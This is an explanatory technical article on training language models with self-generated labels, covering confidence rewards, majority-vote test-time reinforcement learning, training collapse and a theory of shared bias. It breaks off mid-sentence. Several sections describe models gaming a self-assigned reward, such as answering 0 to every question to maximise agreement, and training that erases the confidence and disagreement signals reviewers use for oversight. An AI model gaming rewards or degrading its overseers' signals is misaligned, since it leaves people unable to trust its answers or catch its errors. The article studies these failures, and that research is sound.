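# Training a language model on labels taken from its own internal signals: the risks

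## How a model's internal signals become training labels

Self-labelling trains a language model on labels that come from the model itself. Labels ordinarily come from people, who write good answers or choose the better of two, or from an outside check, such as an answer key or a program's test suite. In self-labelling, a developer measures some quantity in the model while it runs, such as the probability it gives to each word, and uses this internal signal to decide which outputs training should favour. The resulting pseudo-label is used in place of ground truth (the correct answer or verdict, established independently of the model) and may not agree with it.

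The method is inexpensive and needs no answer key, but it carries two risks. The model's mistakes can become training labels that reinforce those mistakes. Training on a signal that developers use to oversee the model can also make that signal unreliable.

### Training after pretraining

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its prediction error over a very large collection of text. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) stresses that good prediction does not make a model helpful or truthful, so developers train it further. According to *WildTrace* (2026), they usually combine supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning.

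In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good responses, which people have typically written. Preference methods take less human effort. The model produces two responses to the same prompt and a labeller marks the better one, which makes a preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic pipeline, in which a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward responses that get a high score, called the reward, from the reward model. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A response sampled from it during training is a rollout.

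This kind of training usually has a brake. The procedure maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is a reference model (usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning) and KL is a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The number β sets the strength of this KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can shrink to a single high-scoring answer.

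### What developers can read off a model

Confidence is how much probability a model assigns to what it writes. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 after "The capital of France is" is confident at that point, and averaging over all tokens gives a score for the whole response. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) lists five confidence-based formulas that researchers have used as rewards. Agreement is a related signal, measured by sampling many answers to the same question and counting how often each one comes up.

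Attention weights set how much each token draws on the others. In "the river bank", the weight from "bank" to "river" may be large, which helps the model tell which kind of bank is meant.

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes on the way to a prediction. One layer may compute several thousand of them for a single token, such as "bank". People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from the activations. Given the activations for a thousand true and a thousand false statements, each labeled, a probe can learn to estimate how likely a new statement is to be false, for example 90%. If a developer then uses the probe's estimates as rewards, some of the information in those ground-truth labels reaches the model being trained. Confidence and attention don't require a probe, because the model computes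 them on every run.

### One question, three ways in

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the policy produces four rollouts. Only rollout A has the right answer, 408, and it has the lowest confidence of the four.

| Rollout | Answer | Confidence | Advantage, answer key as reward | Advantage, confidence as reward | Filter at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 408 | 0.50 | +1.73 | −1.26 | drop |
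| B | 398 | 0.90 | −0.58 | +1.26 | keep |
| C | 398 | 0.80 | −0.58 | +0.63 | keep |
| D | 418 | 0.60 | −0.58 | −0.63 | drop |

The signal can serve as a reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that rollout. With an answer key, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and training strongly raises the probability of 408. With confidence as the reward, the average is 0.70 and the standard deviation about 0.16, so training makes 398 more likely and the only correct response less likely.

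Rewarding confidence also almost always changes the policy even when every rollout in a group is wrong. Confidence scores rarely tie, so the update favors whichever wrong answer scores highest. Under right-or-wrong rewards, the same group would produce advantages of zero and the policy would not change. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) counts that missing update as a weakness, since the computation spent on sampling is wasted.

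As the rule that ranks a preference pair, the same signal would mark B as preferred and A as rejected. DPO trains on such pairs directly, without a separate reward model, by minimizing

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) )

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the policy π equals the reference π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the policy moves probability from 408 to 398. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights a pair more heavily when the policy's shift away from the reference contradicts the label. This helps when the label is correct, but when the label is wrong, DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the policy has begun to favor the correct response.

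An even simpler method is to sample responses, keep those that pass a test and fine-tune the model on them. In *DeepSeekMath* the test is whether the answer is correct. If the test were instead a confidence threshold of 0.75, B and C would pass, and the developer would fine-tune the model on two responses that make the same mistake.

If the policy had been most confident in A, all three procedures would have taught it the right answer without anyone checking. They work the same way whether or not the label is correct. *DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning, filtering, DPO and GRPO as one formula with three parts: where the responses come from, what scores them, and how the algorithm turns the score into a parameter update. Self-labelling changes the second part. The three procedures differ in how much of the signal they use. GRPO uses its size, a preference pair uses only the order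 of two responses, and a filter uses only whether each response falls above or below a threshold.

### Why use a signal that may be wrong

Human labels cost money and reflect the limits of the people who give them. Türkoğlu and colleagues note that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, relied on about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers, whom its developers did not regard as representative of users. They also worry that, in the longer term, people will be unable to give reliable labels in areas where models match or surpass human experts.

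Outside checks are available for some tasks. Tests can check a program, a proof assistant such as Lean can check a formal proof, and a few numerical evaluations can check a proposed integral. No comparable procedure can determine whether a summary of a contract omits an important clause. Agreement among samples does not help much either, because free text has no short final answer to count.

Self-labelling assumes that confidence and correctness go together, and often they do. He et al. found that in competition mathematics, rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its rollouts at first worked as well as training on ground truth. Lower cost is therefore not the only argument for self-labelling.

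### Errors that supply their own labels

A loop forms when the bet fails on a question. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward for a response is the probability the policy currently gives its final answer. Suppose also that the policy starts with the probabilities estimated from the four rollouts, which are 50% for 398 and 25% each for 408 and 418. Rafailov and colleagues give a formula for the policy that best trades off reward against the KL penalty. Its probability for each response is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, one round raises 398 from 50% to 62%, and that higher probability becomes the reward in the next round. If the developer also resets the reference model to the current policy each round, 398 reaches 80% after the second round and 94% after the third, while 408 drops to 3%. If the reference stays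 at the original model, 398 settles near 80%. The policy moves toward 398 in both cases, because the penalty limits only how far it moves from the reference.

Real training behaves much like this on single problems. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a confidence-based reward and no answer key. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, training changed the model's answer, but not always to the correct one.

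Not all training on a model's own output does this. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) point out in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that if a model trains once on an exact, unselected sample of its own responses, the expected change is zero. Something has to skew the sample, and in their experiments this was mostly fitting each answer twice and partly a sampling rule that cut off unlikely tokens. A reward, ranking or filter based on confidence skews the sample by design.

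### Signals that stop being evidence

The other risk is known as Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary targets in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. In an ordinary model, confidence is informative about correctness because training has not rewarded confidence directly. Training that does reward confidence reinforces whatever raises it, whether or not more answers are correct. In the majority-reward runs of He et al., the self-assigned reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

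Training can reinforce a model's errors without making its confidence useless for finding them, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a model answers ten questions, nine correctly with confidence 0.80 and one wrongly with confidence 0.60. If training raises the nine to 0.99 and the wrong one to 0.95, it has reinforced the error and made it much harder to correct, but a reviewer who checks the least confident answers first still finds it immediately. Suppose instead that the model learns to copy out the question before answering. Copied text is easy to predict, so the average token probability rises to 0.97 on all ten responses. The answers and their frequencies in repeated samples have not changed, so no error has been reinforced, but the reviewer can no longer use confidence to find the wrong answer.

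An accuracy test would miss that second outcome, and a milder version of it has been observed in practice. Sumit and colleagues put a 1.7-billion-parameter model through five rounds of fine-tuning on its own answers to 3,000 questions. Its accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice items barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but on the fifth of items where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. The training did not reward confidence, so this is not strictly a case of Goodhart's law, and the result comes from one small model. Still, anyone who accepted the high-confidence answers without checking them would have accepted 50% more errors than before the fine-tuning.

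### Pseudo-labels before language models

Self-reinforcing errors are an old problem in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Its simplest method, self-training, dates from the 1960s and 1970s, according to course slides from the University of Washington. As the survey *Self-training* (2025) describes it, the classifier labels the unlabelled examples, those above a confidence threshold join the training set, and the cycle repeats. In *An overview of proxy-label approaches for semi-supervised learning*, Ruder (2018) writes that the main drawback is that the model cannot correct its own mistakes, and training on the confident ones amplifies them. He adds that confidence predicts accuracy poorly when the unlabelled data come from a different domain.

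*Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) made this idea more formal. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the paper's method adds a term to the ordinary training objective that rewards low entropy on unlabelled examples. Self-training is the special case in which that term has a weight of one. The method assumes that the classes are well separated, so that a good boundary runs through regions with few examples. Grandvalet and Bengio also tested it on data in which the true boundary cut through the clusters. Tuning on the labelled examples then reduced the weight almost to zero, and the method did about as well as if it had ignored the unlabelled data.

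*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) gave pseudo-labels their name. Lee treated the model's most probable class for each unlabelled image as the true one. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, this cut the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2%. Lee raised the weight of the pseudo-labels gradually because too much weight early on disturbed learning from the real labels.

*Weight-averaged consistency targets improve semi-supervised deep learning results* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) used the term "confirmation bias" for what happens when a model acts as both teacher and student and gives its own targets too much weight. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defined it as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network predicted. On a standard image set with 4,000 labels, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4%.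 Training on blends of two images and their labels, which keeps the network's confidence down, reduced the error to 7.2%. With only 500 labels, the error with blending was still 32.1%. At that scale a batch of 100 images held about one real label, so Arazo and colleagues set a minimum number of labelled images per batch. Every method in this line of work had some true labels to train on, but many of the schemes for language models have none.

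### Four questions for every case

1. Where does ground truth enter? It may come in through the examples behind a probe, through a handful of trusted answers, or not at all.

2. Does the signal change while training runs? A policy that scores its own rollouts shifts the yardstick with every update. A frozen copy, an earlier version whose weights no longer change, keeps the yardstick still, although the policy can drift toward responses on which the copy's scores mean little.

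3. Does anyone also use the signal for oversight? If a confidence score serves only to sort training data, little is lost when it wears out. A probe for false statements that developers also run on the finished model is another matter.

4. What independent measure checked the result? A rising reward cannot count, since training raises it by design. The check has to be a held-out measure, one that played no part in training, and it has to bear on the right thing: a test of accuracy says nothing about whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

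## Majority-vote rewards: how a wrong answer reinforces itself

When a question has a short final answer, a language model usually does better if it answers many times and the most common answer counts as its reply. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this vote into a reward. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the very questions it has to answer, without the correct answers. Each round has four steps:

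1. The policy writes 64 responses to a question, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. It does not need more than half of the votes.
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses for training. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
4. GRPO updates the policy, and the updated policy casts the votes in the next round.

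In the 17 × 24 example, 398 wins with two votes out of four. The rewards for 408, 398, 398 and 418 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1, so training penalizes 408, the correct answer, as much as it penalizes 418.

The method can still produce large gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to its score when trained on those problems with their answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

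### Mostly wrong votes, mostly right rewards

At the start of an AIME run, the majority vote picked the correct answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched what an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong response should get a reward of zero, and it does whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if that answer is also wrong. The model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of them, so most wrong responses differed from it and correctly got zero.

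The 92% reward accuracy is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that 6 of 32 responses give the winning wrong answer, 2 give the correct answer and the other 24 are scattered over other wrong answers. Those 24 correctly get a reward of zero, so reward accuracy is 75%. But all six responses that training reinforces are wrong, and the two correct ones get the same negative advantage as the 24 scattered ones.

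Rewarding wrong answers is also a more persistent error than failing to reward correct ones. *TRUER* (2026) reports an audit of majority-vote training on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the last stretch of training, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers, and the rest were correct answers that went unrewarded. Longer training did not consistently make the rewards more accurate.

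### What one update does to the odds

He and colleagues calculated what the vote does to a single problem. They start from Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with its factor of exp(reward/β). A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the factor is e^(1/β) for responses that end in the majority answer and 1 for all others. If p is the majority answer's share before the update, its share after one full step is

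p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is easier to read in terms of odds:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

With β = 1, each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.72. Suppose that answer starts with 40% of the responses and the runner-up with 30%.

| Full steps | Majority answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
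| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The numbers are the same whichever answer is correct. If the majority answer is right, accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 93% without any labels. If the runner-up is right, accuracy falls from 30% to 3%, and the chance that at least one of eight sampled responses contains the correct answer drops from 94% to 25%.

The table assumes that the reference model changes along with the policy. *SIMIT* (2026) points out that with a fixed reference, repeating the exact optimization has no further effect, so the majority answer's probability would stay at 0.64. A fixed reference offers little protection when β is small. At β = 0.1, one step from the same start already raises that probability above 0.999.

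### The theorem and its assumptions

Real training takes smaller steps. He and colleagues model this by letting each update cover a fraction η of the distance from p to p′. They then prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 under two assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update makes real progress toward p′.

In the limit, the policy produces only responses that end in the initial majority answer, in the same relative proportions as the original model. With full steps, the total probability of all other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step, or 0.37 for β = 1. If each update covers only 5% of a full step, the factor is about 0.97, so convergence is slower but the limit is the same.

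The theorem as stated assumes only that the share rises at every step. This is not enough, because a rising share can level off below 1. The proof uses the stronger condition that η never falls below some fixed positive number.

The assumption of a stable majority is plausible for one problem in isolation, since the leading answer only gains probability. It is less plausible when the policy samples few responses, because a runner-up can win a vote by luck, and even less plausible when updates for thousands of other problems change the same parameters. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an earlier version of the result, in which the most probable answer's probability also goes to 1. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a stable majority. In its model of a single problem, a policy rewarded for agreement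 settles on the answer that was initially most probable, from almost every starting distribution, unless something in training keeps the policy trying other answers.

### Training on one problem at a time

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on each of four MATH-500 problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per step so that chance had little effect on the vote. On each problem, the same answer stayed the most frequent throughout, rising from between 7% and 15% of the responses at the start to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps.

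The 25 single-problem runs described earlier test sharpening more broadly, because their reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens rather than a vote. He et al. tracked the greedy answer, which a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. It changed in only three runs, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

The outcome depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two runs that ended well, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the model's most confident response was mostly right, so even these corrections came from a preference the model already had.

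### How wrong labels can help on other problems

Test-time reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy well above that of its initial majority vote. On a set of competition problems, He and colleagues report that a vote over 1,024 responses from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time. After training, the model's single responses were right 68.1% of the time. If training had only sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, its accuracy would have ended at 50.8%, so training on some problems must have improved the answers to others.

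They tested this directly with six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each problem alone. This reinforced the error, but the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on both went from wrong to right.

The experiment shows that the effect exists, but it doesn't measure how common it is. The two test problems are the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the 25 single-problem runs, so He and colleagues already knew that sharpening could fix them.

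In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation of how wrong labels affect training on many problems at once. Reinforcement learning adds up the updates from all the prompts in a batch and applies the sum to one set of parameters. With 64 to 128 prompts in a batch, they found that a prompt's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output for its own problem, and does harm mainly if the errors on many problems push the parameters in the same direction.

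The researchers computed the majority-vote update and the ground-truth update from the same responses in five models. After a correction for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction within the margin of error, so the label errors had no measurable effect on its direction. The researchers also corrupted ground-truth rewards on purpose. Flipping 20% of them at random left the direction of the update almost unchanged, with a cosine of about 1 to the correct update. Flipping 20% by a shared rule, which penalized long correct responses and rewarded short wrong ones, lowered the cosine to 0.29. Flipping 31% by that rule made it negative.

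Wilson and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with majority-vote rewards for 20 steps. Of 66 hard MATH-500 problems on which the model's initial majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, although none of the 66 was a training target. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-response vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, but to 84.5% with rewards based on true labels.

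The evidence for this explanation is limited to short training runs of one model, and the errors in those runs were already accumulating slightly faster than independent errors would. The explanation also cannot account for the six single-problem runs, where the batch contained no other problems to cancel the error. Wilson and colleagues mention another possibility, that Qwen models improve even on rewards unrelated to correctness. The six runs by He and colleagues used a Qwen model, so part of their cross-problem gain may have little to do with the labels.

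### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues followed training for longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. One run used majority-vote rewards and another used ground-truth rewards. They measured accuracy on three separate competition sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), averaging over 32 responses per problem.

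At first the majority-vote run matched or beat the ground-truth run on all three sets. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on the competition problems and the proportion of rewards that agreed with the answer key both fell.

He and colleagues tried to tune the problem away. Their results show what affects the timing:

- When they split each batch into single-prompt updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps. The votes came from a policy that had already changed by the time training used them.
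- With 32 rollouts per problem the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With 8 or fewer it lasted for a full pass through the data.
- Lower sampling temperatures, which make responses less varied, led to less stable votes. A higher temperature postponed the decline but lowered the peak.
- Adding a KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

Nearly every setting ended in decline. Even with the most stable choices combined, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

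The KL penalty may have had little effect because it was too weak, so a stronger one might still help. The default runs had no penalty, and the value He and colleagues tested was β = 0.005. By their own formula, a full step at that value would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^200, so the penalty places almost no limit on where training can end up. They instead suggest that the reward and the penalty pull against each other and make training oscillate. Testing β closer to 1 would help distinguish the two explanations, though a penalty that strong would also hold back the early gains.

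### Why accuracy can fall to almost nothing

Sharpening alone does not explain how far accuracy falls. According to the theorem, if the initial majority answer to a problem is correct, it should stay correct. Yet in the worst runs, fewer than 1% of the rewards matched the answer key. Almost every response was then earning a reward for a wrong answer, including on problems the model could solve at the start.

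*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards. At step 846, the model was still reasoning sensibly. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward.

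A model that gives the same answer to every question reliably agrees with itself, so it earns a high majority-vote reward. This behaviour also breaks the theorem's assumption of a stable majority, because 0 was presumably not the model's most common answer to most of these questions at first. In Wilson and colleagues' terms, it is an error with a shared direction, which a larger batch cannot cancel.

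GRPO also makes this state hard to leave. Once every rollout earns the full reward, all the advantages are zero, so the reward can no longer bring back the lost answers.

The pattern has appeared in more than one research group's setup. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had already reported that majority-vote training kept up with ground-truth training on two sets of mathematics problems, but could collapse after longer training on DAPO. Its remedy was to stop early, using a small held-out set of labelled problems to find when performance peaks. The safe version of the method therefore still needs some labels. The number of training problems also matters.

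### Collapse as a test of the starting model

Since collapse seems hard to avoid, He and colleagues use its timing to compare base models. They define the model collapse step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. They reason that a model whose confident answers are mostly right can train on its own votes for longer before it collapses, and should also gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. A developer choosing between several base models could measure the collapse step first, which costs less than training each model with an answer key.

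They tried this on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, using settings that bring on collapse quickly to save time. The models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also improved more on AIME 2024 when trained with ground truth. The collapse step predicted this improvement better than a common alternative, which compares how often a model is right on one try with how often it is right at least once in 256 tries.

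By the paper's estimate, the test needed 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, while full training runs with ground truth needed 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many.

Seven models is a small sample, and the results fall into two clusters, with three models below 25 steps and four above 110. Much of the correlation could come from the gap between the clusters. If so, the test would separate weak candidates from strong ones but be less useful for choosing among the strong ones.

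The test also requires ground truth, contrary to the claim that it doesn't, even though the training does not. Reward accuracy compares each reward with the one the true answer would give, so seeing when the 1% line is crossed requires an answer key. Agreement close to 100% might serve as a substitute, but it would not distinguish a collapsed model from one that has become consistently right.

### When to trust the vote

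Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why a vote can be wrong. One, which they call population-majority bias, is that the model favours a wrong answer. The other, finite-rollout variation, is that the model favours the right answer, but that answer loses the vote by chance because the model gave only a limited number of responses.

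More responses fix only the bad luck. In the simple case that Wang and colleagues analyse, a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability ρ. The chance that a vote over m responses differs from the model's true preference is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows, but it measures agreement with the model's preference, not with the truth. If ρ is 0.6, votes over 33, 65 and 129 responses are right about 88%, 95% and 99% of the time, and if ρ is 0.4, they are wrong at those same rates.

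Sampling more responses makes the pseudo-label more likely to match the model's most probable answer, which is useful when that answer is right and harmful when it is wrong. This helps to explain why Wang and colleagues saw steadier training as they raised the number of responses from 16 to 64, while He and colleagues saw earlier collapse with more responses. The two studies used different models and datasets, so the comparison is loose.

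Wang and colleagues also propose a training method, PC-Dr.DPO, aimed at the errors that come from chance. It builds preference pairs that favor responses with the pseudo-label's answer, and it makes more cautious updates when the vote was split. In 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, it matched or beat the best of three earlier methods. Two of those 24 were ties on AIME 2025 in which the models started below 1% accuracy and every method collapsed.

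The theory gives reason to expect these failures. When a wrong answer wins by a wide margin, the method treats it as reliable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias is generally impossible to detect without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop, in which a popular false answer gains votes from round to round, and breaks it by checking answers with an external tool.

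The study supports He and colleagues' account of wrong majorities, but it qualifies the idea that training simply preserves the result of the initial vote. After training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its initial vote had solved, along with some that the vote had missed. So it lost some correct majorities and gained others, as expected if problems affect each other through shared parameters.

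### What happens to agreement as a warning sign

Agreement among samples is also useful for oversight. If a model gives five different answers to a question, a reviewer has reason to check those answers. Majority-vote training rewards the model for removing that disagreement.

In one of the failed AIME 2025 runs in Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 0.8% accuracy. During training, the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer rose to nearly 100%, but the most common answers remained almost all wrong. At the start, a reviewer could have seen from the scattered answers that the model was guessing. By the end, the responses agreed too closely to reveal this, although the model was no more accurate.

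Keeping the policy's answers varied can preserve some of this information. Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers to majority-vote training on MATH-500. The bonus prevented collapse and made the model more likely to produce at least one correct answer in 32 tries, but less likely to be right on a single try. They also prove that, in their single-problem model, exploration that treats all answers alike doesn't change the ranking of the answers. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer available without making it the majority answer.

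## Why self-labelling fails on many problems and not on few

Majority-vote training can run for a long time without collapsing if the training set is small. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every run used batches of 32 problems and lasted 600 steps. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more ended in collapse. They ran each of the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and the model never collapsed with 32 problems but always did with 512. They tried no size between 128 and 512, so the threshold for this model could be anywhere in that range.

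Every run had the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain why larger sets fail. As a result, the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set, about 38 times in the set of 512 and about once in the largest, so repetition alone doesn't cause the collapse.

He and colleagues suggest that a small set leads to "localized overfitting". The model can learn its own answers to 32 problems through changes that affect little else, whereas thousands of problems require changes that affect its behaviour everywhere. As evidence, they measured how far each policy had moved from the starting model. After 600 steps the KL divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. (These figures are probably averages per token, since raising one answer from 40% to nearly 100% of responses already costs about 0.9 per response.)

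This is weak evidence for the explanation. A factor of two is modest, and it comes from each run's own training problems, so it doesn't show how much the model changed elsewhere. The model's steady accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 is better evidence that the changes stayed local.

### Small sets at test time

Test-time training uses small sets because a test has few questions. He et al. trained the same model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and, separately, on DAPO-17k. On the 40 problems, the majority-vote reward and the true reward both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy improved on AMC 2023 and on AIME 2024, which was not used in training. The DAPO-17k run rose and then fell as before. They conclude that test-time training is a safe use of the method.

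They also tried a much less favourable case. They sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem and picked 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the responses. They then trained the model using votes over eight responses. In a few early steps, one or two of the 32 votes were right, but after step 100 none were. The responses agreed more and more, yet the model did not collapse, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

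"Safe" here describes the model's performance outside the training problems. It does not cover the answers to the training problems themselves, which are what the developer wants in test-time training. In this run the model became consistently wrong on all 32 problems, so its answers no longer showed the disagreement that might have warned a reviewer. The improvement on other problems is also hard to interpret, because this is again a Qwen model and there was no run with random rewards for comparison.

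Wilson and colleagues give seemingly opposite advice, recommending fresh and varied problems because a model that keeps returning to the same prompts may accumulate errors on them. Both recommendations can be right, because training on many problems carries a different risk, a drift that can ruin the model's answers to all of them.

### A bias that every problem feeds

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces this drift to the parameters that problems share. The theory starts with a single yes-or-no problem, to which the model answers "yes" with probability p. Training draws three answers from the model and rewards those that match the majority.

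A sampled "yes" earns the reward unless both other samples are "no", so its chance of a reward is 1 − (1 − p)². For a sampled "no", the chance is 1 − p². The difference between the two is 2p − 1. Training changes the logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of "yes", and this adds a factor of p(1 − p). The average push on the logit is therefore

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

A positive value pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". The push is zero at p = 0.5, peaks at about 0.096 when p is 0.79, and falls back to zero as p approaches 1. With three samples, GRPO gives the same formula multiplied by √2.

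Ding then writes the logit of problem i as

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The term uᵢ belongs to that problem alone. The term v is common to all problems and could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each problem. In a set of N problems, the average change in zᵢ per step is proportional to

F(zᵢ)/N + λ² × (average of F over all problems)

With N problems, each supplies 1/N of the training signal, so the term specific to that problem changes slowly when N is large. The shared term receives signal from every problem, and its rate of change doesn't depend on N.

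Suppose half the problems start at a logit of +0.5 and half at −0.5. Their pushes cancel, so v does not change. If random variation in the samples then shifts every logit by 0.1 toward "yes", the problems at 0.6 push toward "yes" with a strength of 0.067, and those at −0.4 push toward "no" with a strength of 0.047. The average push is about 0.010 toward "yes", so v moves further in that direction, although nothing in the questions favours "yes".

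If the problems had started at +2 and −2, the same shift would have produced an average push of about 0.004 toward "no", reducing the bias. The effect reverses at a logit of 1.32, where F peaks. A shared bias therefore grows while the model's answers are uncertain and shrinks once they are confident.

The outcome depends on whether sharpening moves the problems out of the undecided range before the shared bias grows too large. Sharpening takes longer when there are more problems, which gives the bias more time to grow. If the bias grows large enough, it pulls every problem to the same answer. In the extreme case, the result would look like the model in the previous section that answered 0 to every question.

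### The critical number of problems

From this race Ding derives the approximate number of training problems above which the model collapses:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

- N_c is the critical number of problems.
- δ is the size of the random bias that starts the process.
- λ is the coupling between each problem and the shared term.
- a is the initial confidence, meaning the distance of each problem's logit from zero.
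- F(a) is the push at that starting point, and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest push.

It is hard to know δ in advance, so Ding fitted a threshold of about 2.6 to simulations, and this number takes the place of ln(1/δ). With an initial logit of 0.5, p is 0.62, F(a) is 0.058 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.514. A coupling of 0.1 then gives

2.6 / (0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 506 problems

Doubling the coupling to 0.2 divides the result by four, to about 126.

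The first result is close to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but this does not confirm the theory, because the coupling of 0.1 is an illustrative value that Ding did not measure in a pretrained language model.

The formula also predicts that less confident models collapse on smaller sets, and that a model whose logits all start beyond 1.32 never collapses. Consistent with this, He and colleagues also observed that a Qwen base model with high initial entropy had lost almost all its reward accuracy by step 200, while a fine-tuned relative with lower entropy stayed above 80%. The two models differ in more than their entropy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

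### How quickly doubt disappears

The formula for F can also be used to check the sharpening theorem's claim that the majority answer's share converges geometrically to 1. Let ε = 1 − p be the remaining doubt. Near certainty F is about ε, and a small change in the logit changes ε by about ε times as much. A plain gradient step of size s therefore removes about sε², and after t steps the doubt is roughly

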